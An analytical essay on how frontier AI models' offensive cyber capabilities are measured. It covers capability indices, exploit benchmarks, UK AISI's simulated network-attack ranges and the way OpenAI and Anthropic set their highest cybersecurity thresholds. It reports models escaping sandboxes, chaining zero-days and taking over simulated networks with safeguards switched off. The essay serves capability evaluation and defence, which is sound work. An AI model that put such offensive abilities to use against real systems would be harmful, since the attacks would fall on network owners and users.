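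Mythos Preview may also have improved more at cybersecurity than at other things. The formula cannot represent this because it gives each model only one ability. Models with the same index score can differ widely on a single test. In Epoch's data, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash both have an index score of 138.6, but they scored 40% and 73% on the school mathematics problems. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* accounts for such differences by giving each model four abilities.

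Epoch AI has a separate index for cybersecurity, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing. It gave Mythos Preview a seven-month lead on that index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On Anthropic's general index, 5.8 points above the line is equivalent to a lead of about five months. The cybersecurity lead looks a little longer, but five months is well within its interval, so these figures are weak evidence of a special leap in cybersecurity, though they don't rule out one in some part of it. The odds ratios suggest that the model improved much more at writing exploits than at causing crashes, but Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, which would make the improvement in causing crashes look smaller than it was.

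Different elicitation is a third possibility. When Claude Opus 4.1 could reason at length before answering, its score on the school mathematics problems rose from 40% to 69%, while its index score rose by only 2 points. Those two results alone would give the test a slope of 0.59, almost as steep as the slope required for Firefox, even though the underlying model was the same.

Anthropic ran the Firefox test with extended thinking switched off, although the models could use a "think" tool between steps. For the AECI trend, Anthropic used each model's best result across all thinking and effort settings. The 72% and the 8-point gain therefore come from different conditions. If Opus 4.6 depended more on extended thinking than Mythos Preview did, switching it off would have widened the gap on Firefox without affecting the index.

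I would give most of the weight to the steep slope, because the test's two flaws are documented, while the other two explanations are only plausible.

### Was Mythos Preview on trend?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, argued that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. He was responding to alarm over the model's METR time horizon, and he relied on a graph by Ramez Naam, a technology writer. Anthropic, however, had reported that its progress sped up with Mythos Preview.

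Marcus and the writer Benjamin Todd were probably looking at the same data. Todd noted that Epoch had not released an official score for the model, and one of his readers replied that the on-trend graph also used Anthropic's AECI figures. Anthropic had published these only as a chart, so a statistical consultant had to read the values off it for the post *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. On those figures, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend line, with wide error bars. Marcus could fairly call that "not far off", while Todd described the same model as about six months of progress in 2.2 months.

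Some of the other disagreement came from confusing two versions of the model. Epoch AI found that an early version, which some outside testers had used, was about as good at cybersecurity as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much better.

Anthropic tried to measure the bend by fitting two straight lines to its best models' scores over time, one before and one after a chosen break, and dividing the second slope by the first. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models marked the break. A range this wide is unsurprising when a single new model accounts for most of the bend. If the second line starts just before Mythos Preview, the whole gain falls within about two months, and an earlier start spreads it over a longer period. Anthropic was most worried about its choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection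 could have made Mythos Preview's lead look larger or smaller.

Even a perfectly measured lead would not have shown whether this was a one-time jump or a change of slope. After a one-time jump, later models improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, whereas after a change of slope they keep moving further above the old trend line. Suppose Mythos Preview really was 5.8 points ahead in April. Six months later, Anthropic's best model would still be 5.8 points above the old line after a one-time jump, but 12.6 points above it if the rate had doubled from April onwards.

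Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the old line. This was weak evidence for a one-time jump, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and so showed little about how fast the best models were improving.

In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5.2, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that the trend was now "better modeled by a change of slope" than by the one-time jump it had reported before. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone were still consistent with a single jump at Mythos, but the unreleased models' scores were not. METR, which had access to both, estimated that Anthropic's index scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

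If that estimate is right, Mythos Preview may not have been a special case. Six months of progress at 1.9 times the old rate would put a model about 6 points above the old trend, almost exactly Mythos Preview's lead in April. The apparent jump could have been an early sign of faster progress, but Anthropic had too few data points at the time to tell.

This comparison assumes that the old trend line is a fair baseline. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had raised a similar doubt about an earlier acceleration in 2024, when developers began to release models that reason before answering.

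Any argument about slopes faces a more basic objection. *General capability and capabilities generally* points out that the size of an index point depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. Ten points at the top of the scale may not be the same amount of improvement as ten points at the bottom. Progress that looks steady on the index could therefore speed up or slow down on another reasonable scale.

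### Plotting success against difficulty

A developer can check for a misleading jump without a broad index by testing the same skill at several levels of difficulty. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes one such method. Irregular prepares a separate set of tasks for each level, runs each task several times and plots the success rate against the level. The curve usually starts near 100%, falls over the middle levels and ends near zero.

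To get a single number for a decision, the tester sets a minimum success rate in advance, such as 10%, and finds the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. The tester then compares that difficulty with what particular attacks require. An attack can often succeed through any of several combinations of skills, so a model is dangerous if it has even one of those combinations.

ExploitBench's stages allow something similar, although they are successive stages of the same attacks rather than separate sets of tasks. Opus 4.7 triggered the flaw in 59% of cases, gained some control inside the sandbox in 29%, and never got out of the sandbox. Mythos Preview reached those three stages in 90%, 85% and 51% of cases, and ran its own code in 44%. If a stage counts as reached at a 10% success rate, Opus 4.7 gets as far as partial control inside the sandbox and Mythos Preview reaches the last stage. At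 50%, Opus 4.7 gets as far as triggering the flaw and Mythos Preview as far as getting out of the sandbox. Mythos Preview is two stages ahead either way, so this comparison depends less on a lucky choice of difficulty than the Firefox score does.

With this method, testers must rank the tasks by difficulty before testing begins, whereas Epoch infers difficulty from the results. If they misjudge what is hard for a model, the curve may rise again at a level that was supposed to be harder. The levels also have no natural spacing, so moving from level 2 to 3 may take much more improvement than moving from 3 to 4.

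A narrow test is still the better evidence on whether a model has a particular dangerous ability. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low index scores despite being very capable in their own field. The general index covers skills such as mathematics, which don't matter to an attacker who wants a working Firefox exploit, and leaves out many of the benchmarks in Epoch's cybersecurity index. If a model improved only at writing exploits, its general score would hardly rise.

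The index helps developers interpret an odd result on a narrow test. Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than Opus 4.6 but kept up with the general trend on the index. A developer who saw both results should suspect an elicitation problem before a loss of capability, and the transcripts did show that Opus 4.7 stopped before finishing tasks.

A developer could also use the two together to estimate how long a reassuring test result will last. A model that succeeds 1% of the time must gain ln 99 / a points to reach 50%. On a test as shallow as the school mathematics problems, that is about 20 points, or a year and a half at Anthropic's old rate. On one as steep as the Firefox test appears to be, it is about 6 points, which takes less than six months at the old rate and about three months at the rate METR estimated. But nobody can estimate a test's slope while every model scores zero, so the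 developer may not learn how steep the test is until the next model passes it.

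## Joining the steps: the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack

A working exploit gives an attacker control of one program. To take over a company's network, the attacker must also explore it, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until they control the most powerful accounts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, where a model must carry out a full sequence of such steps. AISI started with public capture-the-flag exercises, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a summary of a talk by Ghanem (2025), describes these as too simple and unrealistic for advanced models.

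### A 32-step attack

In July 2026, AISI described "The Last Ones", one of its cyber ranges, as a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* divides the attack into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In a note in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the security company for helping to design and build its ranges.

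The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, explain that the model learns whether it has finished the whole attack but gets no feedback on partial progress.

The range is much easier to attack than a well-defended network. Its designers put the vulnerabilities there and arranged them in a chain. The range has no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

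### Average progress and complete runs

Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps over ten attempts and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

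Two models can average the same number of steps but differ greatly in how often they complete the attack. A model that takes over the network in half its runs and gets stuck after step 12 in the others averages 22 steps, the same as a model that always gets stuck after step 22 and never takes over the network.

The April version of Mythos Preview was closer to the second kind. Its ten runs completed about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three runs that finished. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average. This comparison is slightly biased against Mythos Preview because it drops that model's best runs and none of Opus 4.6's, but it shows that the three finished runs account for much of Mythos Preview's higher average.

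Complete runs matter more to an attacker. The average is the better early warning, because every model before Mythos Preview had finished zero runs.

The token budget affects both scores. The April version was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens, so AISI expected it to do better with more. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version levelled off within the budget, at an average that was high but below 32 steps. Some of its runs apparently got stuck in a way that more tokens would not easily fix.

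### Reliability over 32 steps

If all 32 steps are equally difficult and a run ends at the first failure, the multiplication rule gives these results:

| Reliability at each step | Runs that finish | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

An improvement from 95% to 98% would look small in a test of single steps, but it would nearly triple the share of runs that complete all 32 steps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similarly small gap between two OpenAI models. The earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 94% on single network-attack tasks, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. A model that succeeded at each step 94% of the time would finish a 32-step attack only 14% of the time. Irregular found that the two models differed more on longer scenarios than on single tasks.

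Testers also can't easily show that a model is reliable enough by testing the steps separately. If a model succeeds in 20 out of 20 tries at a step, its true success rate could still be as low as 86% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). At that rate it would finish fewer than 1% of 32-step attacks. To show 98% reliability, testers would need about 150 successes in a row on each step.

Dependence between steps can raise the share of complete runs. Suppose that in half its runs a model finds a good plan at the start and every step then succeeds, while in the other half each step succeeds 90% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 95%, but it finishes 52% of its runs, compared with 19% if the steps were independent. Dependence can also lower the share of complete runs, since a model may have to deal with its own earlier mistakes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often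 do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing only single tasks underestimates the risk, but this failure would make such tests overestimate it.

Agents can also retry failed steps. With one try per step, a model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time would finish all 32 about once in 90,000 runs. With three independent tries per step, it would succeed at each step 97% of the time and finish about 42% of its runs. The Last Ones allows such retries, but in a monitored network each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

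The results suggest that the steps are not equally hard. Under the simple rule, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, should have finished about 22% of its runs, but it finished none. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and should have finished about 46%, but it finished 30%. Both shortfalls could be luck, but we would also expect them if a few hard steps stopped most of the runs.

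### What ten attempts can show

The newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, and the April version finished 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37, meaning that if the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for their true success rates overlap widely, at 26% to 88% for the newer version and 7% to 65% for the April one. Testers would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

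The difference between Opus 4.6's 0 of 10 and the April version's 3 of 10 is weak evidence of an improvement (p = 0.21). The newer version's 6 of 10 is much stronger evidence of an improvement over Opus 4.6 (p = 0.01).

The newer version also did better on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. It completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version could not complete it. The April version's failure had shown little about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

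Even in a small sample, one genuine success is enough to show that a model can finish the range. But ten failures are fairly weak evidence that it can't, because a model that finishes one run in four on average would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

### The trend in task length

AISI measures the pace of progress with a set of short, self-contained tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website. It doesn't use its ranges for this because it had only two in May, far fewer than the number of tasks. AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates a time horizon as METR does, but uses the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time instead of half. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

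In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by almost 6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

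The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out any single model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. The figures for the newest models are much less certain, because those models score close to the test's maximum. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

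AISI already makes the test harder by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on The Last Ones. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length. The limit keeps the results comparable over time, but causes them to understate what a model can do with a larger budget.

GPT-5.5's results show that a model can do almost perfectly on these tasks and still often fail to finish a longer attack. It completed five of the six longest tasks every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit, but it finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts.

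### Zero Energy: a hardened network

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range that took it five months to build. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range's security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the simulated company has separate networks for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include automated protection on individual machines, encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI did not deliberately build in a route for attackers. The model starts without login credentials, and its goal is to recover the password hash of an administrator account in the research network. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can sometimes use in its place.

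AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported. With their cyber safeguards switched off, two OpenAI models solved it every time:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | none | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
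| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure in Engadget's headline, and its median run took about three times as long.

A dozen runs are enough here because the difference is so large. Three failures in three runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 12 successes in 12 runs, would give a p-value of 0.002. But Zero Energy can no longer distinguish the two Astra models by success rate, only by time and cost.

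A misconfigured router made the range easier than AISI had intended. It let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

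### Hardened targets and defended ones

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

Finishing The Last Ones doesn't show that a model meets either definition, since the network is not hardened and AISI planned the route. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks after someone had given it access. Repeated failure would be stronger evidence that a model doesn't meet the second definition, because a model that can't follow a prepared route through an undefended network is unlikely to devise one through a hardened network. It would be much weaker evidence about the first, since a model could be excellent at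 finding and exploiting unknown flaws but bad at managing a long attack.

Zero Energy is much closer to the second definition. The models had only a goal, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools to reach it. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that this behaviour supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical.

It is less clear whether the network was hardened enough. In September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened, yet the same model solved it every time. Both findings can be right, because a network can have strong protections and still lack others that would have stopped the attack.

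A hardened network may also lack people who notice an intruder and respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as warning that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Help Net Security reported that Haigh still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

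RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders. Defenders could considerably change how models compare. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but on Irregular's single tasks in evasion Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%, so Astra was no better at avoiding detection. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching and expelling an intruder at each of 32 steps, even a model that made no other mistakes would finish only 19% of its attacks. That might still be enough for an attacker with many possible victims.

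## Calling the highest cybersecurity threshold: OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5.2

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, its highest cybersecurity threshold, on September 1, 2026, three months before AISI published its Zero Energy results. OpenAI based the decision on exploit benchmarks, a few long tests on real software and one outside tester's work. In November, Anthropic had similar benchmark scores for Claude Mythos 5.2 but decided the model had not reached the second of its own cybersecurity tiers.

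### What Critical requires

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is the ability to write, "without human intervention", working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about yet. The second is the ability to plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

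This wording leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". "All severity levels" could mean that a model must write exploits for trivial flaws as well as critical ones, but it more likely means that no level is beyond the model's ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, omits the phrase about severity levels and describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is a weaker condition than "without human intervention", because it would still be met if a person guided every tenth step.

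### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that designation as a precaution. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later general-purpose model, was also High. The *GPT-5.6 system card* describes it as a meaningful step up in cybersecurity but still below the highest level.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol could already find and exploit zero-days in several real systems. Hardened targets seem to have been the obstacle. OpenAI's VulnLMP test required a model to attack hardened, widely used software. *How good is GPT-5.6 for cybersecurity*, a summary of OpenAI's results by the security vendor MindFort, says Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity on that test. OpenAI replaced VulnLMP with other tests when it assessed Astra, so we can't compare the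 two models on it.

On August 6, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it announced this the next day. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI had already introduced stricter isolation and monitoring inside the company because of the August decision, so the September decision mainly affected the release. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

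### A perfect score and a fresh test

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview had fully exploited 18 of them in the original comparison. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

OpenAI allowed five attempts per flaw, compared with three in the original comparison, and a flaw earned full credit if any attempt succeeded. A perfect score therefore doesn't require perfect reliability. If a model succeeded in 60% of its attempts at every flaw, its chances would be:

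at least one success in five attempts: 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%

at least one success on each of the 41 flaws: 0.99⁴¹ ≈ 66%

OpenAI also suspects that contamination inflated the score. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to take control. ExploitGym's AI judge is meant to reject such exploits.

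An attacker doesn't care whether a model remembers an exploit or works it out. But OpenAI's first condition for Critical is about unreported flaws, which a model can't remember. Even a 100% score on ExploitBench with no help from memory would be indirect evidence that a model meets this condition, since the benchmark uses known flaws and supplies the patch for each.

OpenAI built a new version of the test to address the contamination problem, using 20 high-severity flaws in the same engine. The flaws became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra took full control far more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens.

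Astra can't have memorised published exploits for the new flaws, which rules out the simplest kind of contamination. However, 20 flaws in one engine are weak evidence about other software. The set will also stop ruling out memorisation once OpenAI trains a model on data from after August. That model will need a new set, which may be easier or harder. OpenAI can correct for this by running an older model on each new set, as it did with Sol, and measuring the gap between the two models.

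During this test, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its exploits. This is direct evidence that it can exploit zero-days, an ability the test wasn't designed to measure.

Another of OpenAI's benchmarks, Sandbox Bench, does measure it. The model is asked to break 22 targets of three kinds, similar to software OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and Sol on 1, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004 on Fisher's exact test). This brings the evidence closer to "many" systems, but not to "hardened" ones. OpenAI notes that these programs are only a first layer of defence, with stronger layers behind them.

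### Two hardened targets

OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack real products in a laboratory. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the products' source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, additional AI agents that can work on parts of a job in parallel.

One target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had combined several unknown flaws into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The other target was the kernel of a hardened operating system, where Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

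The browser test comes close to "without human intervention". Astra did all the technical work, but people noticed that the first target was unrepresentative and had the model try again. Without them, the run would have ended with an exploit that might not have worked on the official release.

The test also supports the looser reading of "all severity levels". An exploit that takes over the computer running the browser is about as severe as a browser exploit can be. If Astra can write one, it can presumably write less severe ones too.

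If the two products were a random sample of hardened software, two successes in two tries would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 22% (the lower limit at 95% confidence). The sample probably isn't random, and OpenAI describes only these two results although it mentions "several" such evaluations. But the threshold requires success against many systems, not most, so a model that could break 22% of the world's hardened software would still be Critical.

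Irregular's tests covered a much wider range. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a set based on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category.

Differences between the tests may explain why this looks inconsistent with OpenAI's browser and kernel results. Irregular's test gave no access to the public internet, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and let it work on one target for more than a day. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of its targets because some systems may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't check how hard the targets were.

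| Evidence for Astra | Zero-days | Hardened targets | Range of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | no | partly | one browser engine |
| Fresh set of 20 flaws | two, unrequested | partly | one browser engine |
| Sandbox Bench | almost all | first layer only | 10 of 22 solved |
| Expert-led tests | yes | yes | one browser, one kernel |
| FrontierCyber | some | not fully | 86 of 226 solved |

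None of these tests covers the whole first condition. Astra beat fully hardened targets only in the expert-led tests, which were also the narrowest. OpenAI had to infer that a model with both sets of results could attack many hardened systems. The inference is reasonable because browsers and kernels are among the most closely examined software in the world, and many critical systems are probably easier to attack.

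The evidence was weaker for the second condition, which concerns whole attacks. Irregular found that Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol, on CyScenarioBench, where the model must plan and carry out a long attack. That is a large gain, but it doesn't show that the targets were hardened or the strategies new. The later Zero Energy results were better evidence.

### GPT-6 Cyber

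In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. It is a version of Astra trained further to find, exploit and fix software flaws. OpenAI rates it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. If 65% of the benchmark's flaws are exploitable, in line with its designers' estimate, GPT-6 Cyber solved about 75% of the exploitable flaws, Astra 65% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 49%.

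Training is part of elicitation, so the six-point gap between Astra and GPT-6 Cyber suggests how much ability OpenAI's September test missed. The gap was wider for an earlier pair in June, when GPT-5.5 scored 26% and its specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 39.5%, according to SQ Magazine. A developer that tests only its general model could place it below a threshold that a specialised version would soon cross.

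Some of the difference may come from refusals. On another test, RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. Astra refused all of them, even in the less restricted version for approved defenders, so its score of zero doesn't measure its ability. But Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber also did better on most of the tasks that Astra attempted.

The most striking result came from the Linux kernel. OpenAI built an automated system around GPT-6 Cyber that looked for flaws, tested whether they were real, tried to exploit them and drafted fixes. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026) gives the numbers for each stage:

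| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws that the system reproduced | 1,724 |
| Flaws with a working exploit | 948 |

CNA adds that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The experiment cost about $1.2 million in computing credits, or roughly $1,270 per exploited flaw. In the same system, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited only 166 flaws, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The difference must therefore come mostly from the model, unless OpenAI gave Sol a much smaller budget.

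These 948 flaws may not satisfy "many", because the threshold counts systems and the flaws are all in one system. They are also all of one kind. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* explains that the exploits give full control to someone who already has limited access to the machine, so an attacker would still have to gain that access first. However, Linux runs much of the world's digital infrastructure, and a single kernel flaw can affect many critical systems at once.

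In August, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber only High, below its highest cybersecurity threshold, even though The Hacker News (2026) credits the model with finding more than 400 flaws in a popular kernel that could give an attacker greater privileges. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that the company had trained the model specifically to find zero-days and build exploits that combine several flaws.

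People reviewed the Linux results only after the system had written the exploits and patches, so the exploit work fits "without human intervention" well, although OpenAI's researchers had designed the system and chosen the target. OpenAI also says that at least ten of the techniques were new, which is relevant to the second condition. However, a new technique for one step of an attack is not a new strategy for the whole attack.

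A smaller test addresses "critical systems" more directly, because it used software closer than any other test's to what people usually mean by critical infrastructure. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, put the model on the network of a mock power plant and gave it very little information. The model found two zero-days in engineering software for the plant's protective equipment. This was a laboratory exercise, and it doesn't show whether the model could find zero-days in "many" critical systems.

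Most of these figures come from OpenAI, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited. The Firefox results have some outside support, since Mozilla gave a high-severity rating to 81 flaws the model found and has released fixes for many of them. This confirms that GPT-6 Cyber can find serious flaws in a hardened browser, but not that it can exploit them.

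### Anthropic's second tier

Anthropic places its models in cybersecurity tiers that are separate from the four thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, none of which is specifically about cyberattacks. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that a Tier 2 model can "conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". In security, persistence means keeping access to a system after breaking in, and adaptive persistence presumably means keeping that access while defenders try to remove the intruder.

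Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Tier 2. According to Mowshowitz, the model has essentially saturated ExploitBench and solved 341 of the 869 tasks on ExploitGym. It made substantial progress on CyScenarioBench but did not saturate it.

The ExploitGym score is 39.2%, three points below Astra's. It would be a mistake to read much into that difference, because the score varies with the version of the benchmark and the conditions of the test:

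| Model | ExploitGym score | When reported | Developer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | May | below Critical |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | June | below Critical |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | June | below Critical |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | November | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | September | Critical |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | November | Critical |
| Mythos 5.2 | 39.2% | November | below Tier 2 |

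GPT-5.5's score almost doubled between May and June. The May figure comes from the benchmark's designers, who set a two-hour limit, and the June figure comes from OpenAI. For Astra, OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks, no internet access and a limit on tokens instead of time. Such changes probably also explain why GPT-5.6-Cyber appears worse than GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Anthropic's decision is easier to defend given that the task in both exploit benchmarks ends when the model takes control of a program. Tier 2 requires a complete operation and persistence, so exploit scores alone can't show that a model meets it.

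They can't rule it out either. The best evidence against it would be repeated failure at something a complete operation needs. Long scenarios such as those in CyScenarioBench are the obvious test, but an unsaturated score shows only that the model sometimes fails. Mowshowitz, who accepts that he doesn't know where the threshold should be, asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind.

### Do the companies disagree about the models or the line?

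The exploit benchmarks give little reason to think Astra is far more capable than Mythos 5.2. Both score at or near the maximum on ExploitBench, and their ExploitGym scores are close. But the two companies define their highest cybersecurity thresholds very differently. OpenAI requires either of two abilities, while Anthropic requires several together.

Suppose a reviewer is 70% sure that a model meets each condition in either definition, and that the conditions are independent. If we count Anthropic's wording as three conditions (complete autonomous operations, new offensive capabilities and adaptive persistence), the results are:

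either of OpenAI's two conditions: 1 − 0.3² = 91%

all three of Anthropic's: 0.7³ = 34%

The reviewer would call the model Critical and also say, without contradiction, that it is probably below Tier 2. The numbers are invented, and in reality a model that meets one condition is more likely to meet the others. That would bring the two results closer together, but "either" would still be easier to satisfy than "all".

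Anthropic's own claims suggest that Mythos 5.2 might well be Critical under OpenAI's threshold. In April, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in all the major operating systems and browsers "when directed by a user to do so". If the user only had to make an initial request, even this older model came close to meeting OpenAI's first condition.

But OpenAI might not have considered the claim sufficient. According to MindFort, GPT-5.6 Sol matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and OpenAI kept Sol at High. OpenAI would probably have wanted to see Mythos Preview attack hardened targets without human guidance, as it later did with Astra.

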